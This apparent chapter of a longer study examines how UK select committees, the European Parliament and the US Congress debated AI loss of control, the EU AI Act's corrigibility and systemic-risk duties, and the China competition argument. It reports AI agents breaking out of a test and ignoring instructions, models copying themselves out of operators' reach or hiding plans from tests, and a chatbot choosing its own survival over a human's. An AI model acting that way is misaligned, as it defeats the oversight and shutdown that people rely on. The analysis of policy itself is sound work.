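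The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September 2026 and called for an AI bill and a single regulator. According to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, existing regulators could neither test a system before its release nor block a dangerous one. The committee wanted the law to classify systems by risk and impose the heaviest duties on the riskiest.

Most of the risks in the report are familiar, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. But Mondaq's summary of the report, *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, lists two that are part of the argument about loss of control. Witnesses had warned of language models that nobody could fully understand or predict, and of behaviour at odds with human values. The committee also warned that AI systems can ignore or override instructions, and cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out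 of a test.

The committee held its last evidence session almost five months before that incident. Its best example of a system escaping control therefore came from the news, and it could not ask these witnesses what the incident proved. An agent that ignores its instructions is some evidence for the second step of the argument, that nobody can reliably set a system's goals, but it doesn't show that the agent would have resisted being switched off.

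A human rights framework also fits some of these dangers better than others. The chair, Alex Sobel, said that people should know when AI is involved in decisions about them and have "avenues of redress" if something goes wrong. Redress can help someone whom a biased program has turned down for a job, but not after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Sobel evidently saw the need for something stronger. On 8 September he introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a ban. Sobel's was a private member's bill, which means the government did not sponsor it, and few such bills become law.

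### The companies and the off switch

Other committees responded to the July incident more directly. On 4 September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan about the agents' escape (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It wanted to know, among other things, whether they would accept a duty to report deceptive behaviour by AI and evidence of "loss of human control", according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

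On 13 October the committee heard from all four companies, four former employees of AI companies and several senior officials. It asked the executives whether AI safety now needed binding law, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said it did. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said some rules should be compulsory, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was to work on standards, and Rob Sherman of Meta praised Britain's existing regulators.

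The committee put one question to all four, which made their differences plain. This would have been harder in rounds where every member starts a new subject. Liam Byrne, the chair, told Wired that the committee had aimed to show these differences and to show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. The second aim comes close to reaching a conclusion before hearing the witnesses, despite the House's guidance to members.

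The executives' published answers on danger were mostly about misuse. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Booth-Smith said that cybersecurity was the most immediate risk, with Anthropic's Mythos model finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month, and that models could possibly help people make biological or chemical weapons. Duff Gordon came closer to discussing loss of control when he explained why OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", he said. He offered the decision as proof that OpenAI took safety seriously. It is some evidence of that, but it is equally evidence that the company had trained a model whose behaviour it did not trust, and that the decision not to release it was entirely OpenAI's.

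Metcalfe's question about pulling the plug came up again, this time about commercial models. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports Duff Gordon as saying that if British intelligence or the government's AI Security Institute warned that a model was dangerous, OpenAI would treat the warning as a top priority and could halt the model's training or release. Booth-Smith promised that Anthropic would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that their companies could not always switch off a model running on another company's computers. In 2023 Cohen had imagined a machine that secretly copies itself out of reach. By 2026, the companies themselves were putting copies of their models on partners' computers for ordinary business reasons. The partners would no doubt cooperate in an emergency, but shutting down a model through them would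 take longer than switching it off directly.

Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, said the institute did not approve or reject models and could not stop a company from releasing one that the institute considered dangerous, Infobae reported. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for the moment.

*Guardrails for Growth*, the committee's report on the inquiry, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release. The MPs insisted that the safeguards apply during development as well as after deployment. This goes well beyond the sectoral approach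 MPs endorsed in 2024, which did not cover systems not yet in use.

The former employees had described commercial pressures and contracts that discourage staff from speaking up. The MPs listed weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in British safeguards. They also noted that companies set different thresholds for danger and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

### The Prime Minister's letter

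On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other select committees, and read out parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Burnham told the MPs that AI able to build better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

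A warning from the government's own testing body carries more weight than one from a doctoral student, even though the institute expressed uncertainty. However, the passages Burnham read out are a less complete argument than Cohen's reply to Crouch. They explain why people might fail to keep up with AI, but not why a system would work against them.

Burnham also said he wanted international agreement in four areas. The first was that AI should follow people's wishes and that users should be able to point out its mistakes to it. Fletcher had asked for much the same in 2023, a machine that knew it had a higher master, and Cohen had doubted that regulators could write such a rule.

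## European Parliament debates on foundation models and the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers loss of control over AI, although the members of the European Parliament who voted for it had hardly discussed that danger in plenary. Parliament held two plenary debates on the Act. The first, on 13 June 2023, was about Parliament's position for negotiations with the national governments, and the second, on 12 March 2024, was about the negotiated text. Members voted the day after each debate. They adopted the position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Agence Europe, *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*), and the final text by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

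The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The draft mainly covered uses of AI, which it sorted by risk. Parliament later added rules for foundation models.

### What the speakers talked about

The European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), the verbatim report of the June debate, contains 62 speeches besides the chair's. The report of the March debate (European Parliament, 2024) contains 33. The table omits one of those 33, in which Seán Kelly only complained that he had sat through the whole debate and the chair had not called him. The table counts a speech under every subject the speaker named, even to dismiss it, so one speech can count several times. It treats opening speeches, closing speeches, questions and answers as separate speeches.

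| Subject | 13 June 2023 (62 speeches) | 12 March 2024 (32 speeches) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, existential danger or loss of control | 5 | 1 |
| Systemic risk | 0 | 1 |
| Facial recognition, other biometrics or surveillance | About 26 | About 13 |
| Fundamental, human or civil rights | About 26 | About 12 |
| Copyright or other intellectual property | 3 | 3 |
| Innovation or competitiveness | About 35 | About 22 |

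Another reader would get slightly different totals, because speakers often mentioned innovation only briefly and politely, and about nine speakers in June argued about police powers without naming facial recognition. In March, Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens said that the Act was an attempt to "control the future developments before they control us". This sounds like a figure of speech, so the table does not include it as a warning about loss of control.

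Language is another difficulty, because members spoke 15 languages in June and some words are ambiguous. The Polish word *kontrola*, for example, can mean either command over something or a check on it. Karol Karski, a Polish conservative, listed a lack of *kontrola* over self-learning algorithms among the main concerns about AI. He may have meant that the algorithms could escape human command, or only that nobody inspects them. He made the remark in a written statement, so it is not in the table, which covers only what members said aloud.

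The counts also reflect what members still disagreed on more than what they believed. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal and one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament as rapporteurs, said there was "overwhelming consensus among all political groups" on the rules for foundation models. The groups disagreed about whether police should be allowed to use facial recognition in public places. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) wanted exceptions to a ban on real-time use, for example to find missing children or prevent terrorist attacks, and members were about to vote on its amendments.

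Most of the memorable arguments were about police use of AI. Jeroen Lenaers of the EPP said that 76 percent of abducted children who are killed die within three hours. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens group, replied in effect that such systems had never found a terrorist and that up to 99 percent of the people they flagged were innocent. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, told a story about a Pentagon system that failed to detect eight soldiers, some of whom had somersaulted for 300 metres or hidden under cardboard boxes. He was arguing that AI is dangerous because it is unreliable, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that a system might become too capable to stop.

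### Five mentions of catastrophe

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat and the other rapporteur, mentioned extinction in the first sentence of the June debate. He said that the world was watching Europe amid repeated alarms, including about sentient algorithms wiping out the human race, and that the big technology companies often raised them. He said Europe had meanwhile worked on a concrete answer to existing risks rather than futuristic ones.

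Benifei made the loss-of-control argument easier to dismiss by adding sentience, which the argument does not require. His point about priorities was better, because legislators could already act on discrimination by hiring software, while nobody had shown members what a rule against loss of control would look like.

The other four speakers took the danger more seriously, but each relied on someone else's authority. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the Greens group, cited a 2022 survey in which, she said, half of AI researchers put the probability that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent. She asked who would board a plane with those odds. Unlike crash rates, which come from a long record of flights, the researchers' estimates were guesses about machines that did not exist. Geese then turned to disinformation and deepfakes and did not return to extinction.

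Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish conservative, repeated the warning in that spring's open letter that people were building digital minds that even their creators could not fully control. She ended by saying that we must not risk losing control of our civilisation. She also praised the Act's bans on social scoring and biometric identification, though neither ban would prevent the loss of control she warned about. Francesca Donato, an Italian independent, approved of the Act but had doubts about AI developing out of control, and mentioned that more than 1,000 experts and entrepreneurs had asked for a moratorium.

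Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who had called the technology an existential threat. Andrews added that people had committed genocide and built nuclear weapons without AI, and concluded that legislation should focus on "the intended use of the technology and not on the technology itself". That conclusion does not follow from Hinton's warning, because rules about uses do little to prevent loss of control over AI.

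None of the five explained why a machine might resist correction. A typical speech lasted about a minute, which helps explain the omission, but Cohen had given British MPs a reason in a few sentences about a bear and a bag of treats. The five had apparently learned the argument's conclusion from letters and interviews without the reasoning behind it.

Three more speakers came close to the subject. One of them, Milan Uhrík, a Slovak nationalist who had programmed AI during his doctorate, recalled that when a student asked Microsoft's chatbot to choose between its own survival and a human's, it chose its own. This relates to resistance to correction, but a chatbot that has learned from human writing can produce such an answer without any aim of surviving. Uhrík then discussed who would go to prison if a self-driving car killed someone.

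Philippe Olivier of France's National Rally told members that specialists expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 2029 and to be a billion times more intelligent than all human brains by 2045. He used the forecast to complain that Europe was falling behind in technology. Alessandro Panza of Italy's League said AI had enormous destructive potential and cited Musk and Altman, then warned the Commission against seeking too many rules.

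Some members thought there was already too much fear. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, said, "I do not think AI is a risk, but a chance." She compared it to a hammer, which nobody would ban because somebody might hit a finger with it. The analogy fits misuse and accidents, but it depends on AI being a tool, which proponents of the loss-of-control argument dispute for future systems. Clare Daly, of the Left group, was sceptical for a different reason. She told members not to believe the hype, because AI would be "just more of the same, but faster and probably much worse".

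A pause had no more support in the Parliament than in the Senate. Commissioner Thierry Breton said the Act was about setting a clear framework, not about the pause some people were suggesting. Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP told members to be realistic because there would be no pauses or moratorium.

### The duties for foundation models

Benifei said the new chapter on systems like ChatGPT was a way to get transparency and reduce discrimination and illegal content. Tudorache mentioned duties of diligence and disclosure about copyrighted training material. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Greens group, welcomed binding limits on large models instead of self-regulation, and reporting on their environmental impact.

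Parliament's text contained more than these speeches suggest. It required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to health, safety and democracy, and to involve independent experts in evaluating the models. Developers also had to achieve appropriate levels of "corrigibility" (how readily people can correct a system), a requirement that directly addresses the third step of the loss-of-control argument. Nobody used the word in the debate, though Sabrina Pignedoli, an Italian independent, came closest when she said that monitoring and correcting errors must be constant. She seems to have been thinking of a product that makes mistakes.

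The text required an appropriate level of corrigibility but left developers to determine what that level was. Corrigibility is hard to achieve, and no one knew how to measure it in a very capable system. But developers would at least have had to consider what level was appropriate before releasing a model.

The duties also conflicted with the principle, which speakers repeatedly praised, of regulating the use of technology rather than the technology itself. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, called a focus on use "the future-proof one". Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said that opportunity and risk always lie in the application, and Susana Solís Pérez, a Spanish liberal, said it was vital to distinguish technology from its use. Montgomery had recommended the same approach to the Senate a month earlier. A duty to test a foundation model applies to the technology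 itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it. No one mentioned this conflict, although members were about to vote for both the duties and the principle.

Hahn said Parliament had settled on quality standards for general-purpose and generative AI, instead of bans or a high-risk classification, because the Act should not give in to fantasies of overregulation. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian member of the EPP, described the result in writing as an intermediate category with extra transparency duties.

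### OpenAI and the high-risk label

OpenAI had wanted to avoid the high-risk label. A week after the debate, Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. Parliament's position did not put every general-purpose system in the high-risk class, which would have imposed the Act's heaviest duties on all the main products of a company like OpenAI.

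The outcome matched OpenAI's request on this point, but that does not prove that the company caused it. Many members disliked burdens on business without any prompting, and one can reasonably argue that a chatbot that helps write a birthday card should not need the same paperwork as software that screens job applicants. Parliament also gave foundation models their own duties, which the Commission's proposal had not contained. OpenAI's argument in Brussels that risk depends on how people use a model does not fit easily with Altman's testimony in Washington that the strictest rules should depend on what a model can do.

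Both rapporteurs spoke as though the industry's alarm supported their law. Tudorache said that "the digital giants" were increasingly "fearing their own products", and Benifei said many who had once warned that rules would hold back innovation now agreed they were necessary. Benifei also promised that neither big companies nor governments would persuade Parliament to dilute the text, and Breton said the EU would accept no interference from private interests. TIME had not yet published its report on OpenAI's amendments, so no member could ask either man about them.

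### Von der Leyen's warning

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, took the risk of extinction seriously in her State of the Union speech to Parliament on 13 September 2023. She recalled that hundreds of AI developers and academics had recently warned of the urgent need to "mitigate the risk of extinction from AI", ANSA (2023) reported. The warning was a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell had signed it.

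Von der Leyen proposed a global panel similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), made up of scientists, technology companies and independent experts. The IPCC reviews research for governments but does not regulate. A similar panel could help to settle how serious the danger from AI was, which would have helped a Parliament that had relied on a survey and an open letter. It would not reduce the danger by itself, and technology companies would be helping to judge their own products.

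According to Mangin in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*, von der Leyen also called the AI Act "a blueprint for the whole world" and asked for it to be adopted as soon as possible. She wanted AI development to be "human-centric, transparent and responsible". Benifei had presented the Act in June as a response to concerns other than extinction, but a listener could easily have assumed from her speech that it was Europe's response to extinction risk.

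Her warning left little trace in the next plenary debate on the Act. Nobody who spoke on 12 March 2024 mentioned extinction.

### What the negotiators settled in private

Parliament, the governments and the Commission began their negotiations, known as trilogues, on the evening of the June vote. Trilogues take place behind closed doors, so any account of them comes from the participants, who have reasons to make their own side look good.

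In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly objected to the rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, and argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology as such. Andrews had used almost the same words in June. Members had applauded this principle in public, and the three governments were now using it to oppose the part of Parliament's position that mattered most for loss of control.

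The three governments had good reason to worry that strict obligations would cost small companies proportionally more than OpenAI or Google. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both promising young developers of large models. But codes of conduct let a company decide for itself what it has promised, and they are least useful when a company fears that a more careless rival will overtake it.

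The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023. Breton later told members that their session had lasted 38 hours and was the longest trilogue in EU history. Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* gives a little over 37 hours, and reports that two parliamentary committees then approved the deal by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Van Sparrentak thanked the staff who had stayed all night and called the session's length "ridiculous".

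In March, Breton credited Parliament with the rules on general-purpose models and said that the Act would not have been effective without them. Benifei said that Parliament had stood firm on the safety of the most powerful models. Hahn admitted that Parliament had failed to get governments to accept its ban on facial recognition, though it had won some legal safeguards. Cornelia Ernst of the Left complained that a long list of exceptions left little of the ban.

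The June debate was evidently a poor guide to what the negotiators could achieve. Members spent far more of it on surveillance than on foundation models, but Parliament seems to have largely lost on surveillance and won on foundation models.

Vitanov called the Act one of the most heavily lobbied pieces of EU legislation. He said Parliament's positions and meetings were public, but the Council, where the governments sit, owed citizens an explanation. Tudorache said he would have thanked the Council if anyone from it had been present. Their complaint is fair, but Parliament's negotiators took part in the same closed talks, and nobody can check from a recording what they gave up or why.

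After the final vote, Breton declared online, "Democracy one, Lobby zero", according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024). He had been more modest the day before, when he told members that the negotiators had listened to every lobby that wanted to speak. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of the Left group, said instead that the profits of the richest had beaten safety. She overstated her case, since the rules on powerful models survived. But Breton's "Lobby zero" is also hard to defend, because OpenAI had avoided the high-risk label and the governments had obtained their exceptions.

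Parliament voted on a provisional version of the AI Act because the EU's legal linguists had not yet corrected the translations, Agence Europe (2024) reported. Parliaments often vote on imperfect drafts, and the linguists are not supposed to change the substance. However, the use of a provisional text makes it less likely that many members had studied how the Act defined a systemic risk.

### Loss of control in the final Act

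The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text that members approved, sets two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models, the new name for foundation models. Developers generally have to document a model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

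The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Probably only one or two models had reached that level by the time of the vote. Altman had called training compute the easiest measure. Because it becomes outdated as methods improve, the Commission can change the threshold or place a smaller model in the stricter class. Van Sparrentak had wanted compulsory testing for all large language models, "instead of only the largest ones".

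A developer in the stricter class must test its model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, gives examples of systemic risks. They include misuse, such as help with making biological weapons, and loss of control, such as models that copy themselves or do not act as people intend.

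A recital creates no duty, but regulators and courts use recitals to interpret a law's duties. A company assessing systemic risks under the Act would so find it hard to justify leaving out loss of control on the grounds that it is science fiction. In this respect European law went further than anything the US Congress had passed, although Congress had heard Russell and Bengio in person and the plenary had heard no experts.

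The duties have two weaknesses. The developer carries out most of the tests, and Cohen's objection about systems that hide their plans applies to those tests. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a product goes on the market. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, told members in March that his group had fought for that exemption. It protects universities and small companies from pointless paperwork, but a model might escape its operators during development, as Altman had conceded to the Senate. The Act still requires a developer to notify the Commission once it knows a model will cross the threshold, so officials should at least learn that such a model is coming.

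None of this was discussed on 12 March. Only Breton used the word "systemic", in one passage about the two levels of duties. Tudorache came closest to the underlying worry when he said that AGI was "something we need to prepare for" and would raise ethical, moral "and yes, even existential questions", and that the Act was a first answer to them. By "existential" he could have meant extinction or the meaning of human life in a world of cleverer machines. He ended by saying that, as a parent, he was more confident about his children's future because of the Act. The next speaker talked about legal certainty for companies.

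Tudorache's optimism depended on enforcement, which was still some time away. In June 2023 Breton had told members that the law would not take effect until 2026, and had promoted a voluntary pact for the period before then. More than 350 organisations had joined it by March 2024. The adopted Act gave developers of general-purpose models a year to comply after it entered into force, and the Commission could not fine them until a year after that. A new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise the most powerful models.

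Responsibility for that work passed in December 2024 to Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician who had been an EPP member of the Parliament during the June 2023 debate. In that debate, she said that most uses of AI were low-risk, and that the systems needing closer supervision were those that decide who gets a university place, a job or a bank loan. She did not mention the models that her officials now have to assess for loss-of-control risk.

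## Competition with China as an answer to safety arguments

In the loss-of-control argument, competition is part of the danger, because a developer that pauses to make its systems safe may fall behind one that carries on. Speakers in Congress have also used competition to answer this argument, saying that if the United States holds back, China will not, and the world will be worse off. At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, speakers had already raised most of the points in this reply, though nobody made it at length.

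### China in the hearing of May 2023

Senator Coons told the witnesses that the Chinese were insisting that their AI "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He wanted instead to promote AI that strengthened open markets, open societies and democracy. He then asked Montgomery whether the EU's approach to regulation was the right one. She said it was, and did not mention China.

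Coons worried about the content Chinese models would produce and whose interests they would serve. That worry assumes a developer can choose a model's values and rely on the model to act on them. Altman had just told him that policymakers needed tools that let them say, "Here's the values, and implement them." Those tools would work equally well in China. The loss-of-control argument starts from doubt that anyone has such tools. If that doubt is justified, the Communist Party cannot rely on its models either.

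Coons also asked Marcus which international body could convene a discussion of standards and "also reflect our values". Coons suggested the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example, four months before von der Leyen proposed something similar to the European Parliament. Marcus said he was still feeling his way, and named the UN, UNESCO and the OECD. A body that includes China is unlikely to reflect American values very closely, and Coons did not say whether he would rather give up China's membership or the requirement that the body reflect American values.

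Senator Durbin said that an American agency could regulate American companies but would have no say over what was "going to bombard us from outside the United States". Marcus thought that companies might support common rules to avoid the cost of training a separate model for each of some 190 countries. Altman thought that the United States could set standards other countries would have to work with, because advanced chips were in limited supply and it had power over the companies involved.

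Senator Graham told Altman that any international arrangement would fall short unless it dealt with "the China part of it". Graham had just argued for a licence and an agency, so he evidently saw China as a gap in the plan rather than a reason to abandon it. He then moved on to drones and asked whether AI could let one select its own target. Altman said, "I think we shouldn't allow that." Graham asked again whether it was possible, and Altman said, "Sure."

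Senator Peter Welch, who wanted a new agency to regulate AI, asked Altman what could go wrong with one. Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In his opening statement, he had said that powerful AI should be developed with democratic values in mind, which made American leadership "critical". In 2023, he thought the danger from China was a reason to design the licensing agency carefully.

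Blumenthal said near the end that the hearing had not dealt with national security. He sat on the Armed Services Committee, where classified briefings on AI had "abounded", and he called the threats from adversaries "very real and urgent". He may have been right, but nobody watching the recording could judge, because the evidence was secret. He said "The world won't wait" when a pause came up a few minutes later.

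Marcus replied by distinguishing research from large-scale release. He said research had to continue in order to keep pace with foreign rivals, but a company could release a system to one million or ten million people before releasing it to 100 million or a billion, and so find the problems sooner. Senator Booker responded only to the idea of a pause, saying that no body existed to enforce one.

### Russell and Bengio on China's position

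At the hearing of 25 July 2023, senators came closer to asking how far ahead the United States was. In his opening statement, Amodei offered an answer to the objection about China before anyone had raised it. He argued that protecting the supply chain for AI would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. By this reasoning, safety tests would do less to reduce the US lead if rivals could not get the best chips or steal the best models.

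Hawley asked where the chips came from, and Amodei said that an important manufacturer, TSMC, was in Taiwan. When Hawley asked whether Congress should restrict or ban components made in China, Amodei suggested worrying instead about where American products ended up. He said a company might spend millions of dollars training a model, only for a foreign state or a criminal group to steal it.

Hawley then asked what would happen to AI production if China successfully invaded Taiwan. Russell said the United States would be in "a huge amount of trouble" if this happened tomorrow, although he understood there were plans to sabotage TSMC's plants so that China could not use them. Hawley called that the best case and urged the United States to separate its supply chains from China's quickly. Amodei agreed that this was urgent. He thought moving production would take about five to seven years, but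 he expected dangerous biological uses of AI in two or three.

Blumenthal asked who America's closest competitors were and whether there were "rogue nations" that the United States should bring into an international body, so he was asking about cooperation as well as rivalry.

Russell named the United Kingdom as America's closest competitor, mostly because of DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. He had visited the main Chinese institutions working on AGI a month earlier, and thought that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat they posed. He said they were mostly building much worse copies of American systems. China had publicly said it wanted to lead the world in AI, and was probably investing more public money than the United States but less private money. It was strongest in surveillance. Russell had sat on a panel in Tianjin at an awards event for the top 50 Chinese AI start-ups,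 about 40 of which had state security as their main customer. They were very good at recognising voices, faces and the way people walk, but well behind on reasoning and planning. He thought the government was also ruining a good academic sector by making researchers meet publication targets.

Blumenthal remarked, "Hard to produce a superhuman thinking machine if you don't allow humans to think." If he meant this seriously, it weakened the concern he had raised in May that adversaries would race ahead during a pause.

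Russell's account was more informative than anything else the senators had heard in public about China, because he had been there and described specific companies and abilities. But it was soon outdated. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the leading American ones in reasoning, the area where Russell had thought China was weak.

Bengio said research on defences against rogue AI should stay among allies, perhaps beginning with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, and that some of it should be classified. But he said every country should follow basic safety rules, perhaps through the UN, because viruses cross borders and someone could build a dangerous system wherever the rules were weakest. "We need to agree with China on these safety measures, as the first interlocutor," he said.

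The two tasks may be hard to keep apart, because research on stopping a rogue system probably involves learning how one would behave, and a rival could reasonably suspect that the secret part of the programme was for building weapons. Bengio did not say how anyone would check that China was keeping to an agreement. Blumenthal called the witnesses' observations "extremely timely and important" and asked about safety brakes.

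### The Commerce Committee hearing of May 2025

Altman's next congressional hearing, on 8 May 2025, was about winning the race with China to dominate AI, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*. The Senate Commerce Committee called it *Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation* (2025), whereas Blumenthal's subcommittee had called its 2023 hearings "Oversight of A.I."

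Before the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he wanted to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain and unleash American dominance" (*Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). Amodei had asked the Senate to protect the same supply chain, which would require some restraints. The witnesses were Altman, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four represented companies that profit when the country builds more AI, and the panel included no academic researcher or former employee with a grievance.

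Cruz presented the country with a choice between American freedom and European control. This left out most of what witnesses had proposed in 2023, including Altman's licence for a few very powerful models. It also exaggerated European control, at least for the models OpenAI makes. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model does most of the safety testing itself and does not need a licence to release the model.

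In 2023 Altman said licensing could help America lead, but in 2025 he rejected the idea of requiring approval before release. According to a summary of the hearing quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before releasing them. Mowshowitz asked whether this meant OpenAI was planning not to vet its own.

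That reading is probably unfair to Altman, because Cruz had asked him about European-style government approval. A company can test its models thoroughly and still object to waiting for an official's permission. But a licence is government permission, and Altman had told Graham two years earlier that an agency should be able to issue and revoke licences.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed a much milder measure, support from the National Institute of Standards and Technology for developing AI standards. She argued that standards could help an industry move fast, as they had with electricity. Su, Intrator and Smith said the country did need it. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

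In the summary Mowshowitz quotes, Altman later asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Taken strictly, this rules out any safety test that a model could fail, since failing would delay its release. He may only have meant that the delay should be short. To find out, the senators would have needed to ask how long a delay he would accept, and for how much reduction in risk.

Senator Brian Schatz asked what the race was for. In *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*, Brown (2025) wrote that lawmakers and technologists agreed that AI could transform business, culture and geopolitics. That agreement does not establish what winning would mean. Smith thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. If so, a reputation for safety is an advantage, because customers can choose another supplier after a disaster.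 If winning means being first to build superintelligence, a few months could matter a great deal, and so could whether the winner would be able to control it. Cruz's choice between freedom and control does not help decide between these aims.

### How far Altman moved

The introduction to the transcript on Hendrix's website described the hearing as a "notable shift in posture" for some industry leaders, including Altman. The emphasis had certainly shifted. Altman had already warned Welch about China in 2023, but at that time he considered the argument compatible with a licensing agency.

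A defender could say that his position never really changed. He had always wanted to exempt smaller companies and current models, and opposing a broad European-style approval system is consistent with supporting a narrow licence for the most dangerous systems. This defence explains his answer to Cruz better than his answer to Cantwell, because a technical standard is a much lighter burden than a licence, and someone who still wanted the licence would presumably have welcomed the standard.

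Altman could also have changed his mind for an honest reason. China's best models had improved, so the United States would lose more of its lead from the same delay than it would have in 2023. But American models had also improved, which increased the danger he had wanted the licence to control. Whether the case for licensing had become weaker or stronger depends on which of these changed more, and that cannot be judged from the word "disastrous". The political climate had changed too. The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety in January, and a chief executive who wanted government help with power and data centres had little to gain by asking for a regulator.

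### The House select committee

On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon; and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank. Given its purpose, the committee might have been expected to treat safety as a distraction from the race with China.

Beall instead treated rivalry and loss of control as problems to solve together. He wanted the United States to win the competition for commercial and military advantage, but thought both countries could lose a race to superintelligence. Clark asked for tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing of models, much as Amodei had in 2023.

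Some members reasoned similarly. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, did not want anyone to release AGI, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. The usual account of two rivals, in which each side's AI does what that side wants, omits this danger.

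Many policies serve both of Beall's aims, safety and victory. Better security at American laboratories keeps models away from Chinese spies and would probably also make it harder for a model to copy itself out. Government experts who can measure what a model can do are useful to both the military and safety regulators. The two aims would conflict if, for example, a powerful American model failed its safety tests when a Chinese competitor was three months behind, and someone had to decide whether to wait.

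The joint approach did not become the rule in the House. In January 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing titled *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*. The witnesses were two former deputy national security advisers, Matt Pottinger and Jon Finer, and the economist Oren Cass. They were well placed to discuss China, but none was an AI researcher who could speak from experience about whether the winner of such a race could control the AI it built.

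### The argument in steps

The argument from competition has three steps.

1. Safety rules would slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down to match.
3. China would then gain the lead, and this would be worse than the risks that the rules were meant to reduce.

How much a rule slows developers depends on the rule. Amodei told the subcommittee in July 2023 that a duty to report accidents would not slow innovation. The limits Marcus proposed on mass release would not restrict research. Russell went further and said that there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", since a system that harms people is "simply not good AI". A safe system may well be the better product, but Russell's claim leaves out the time it takes to find out whether a system is safe. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4.

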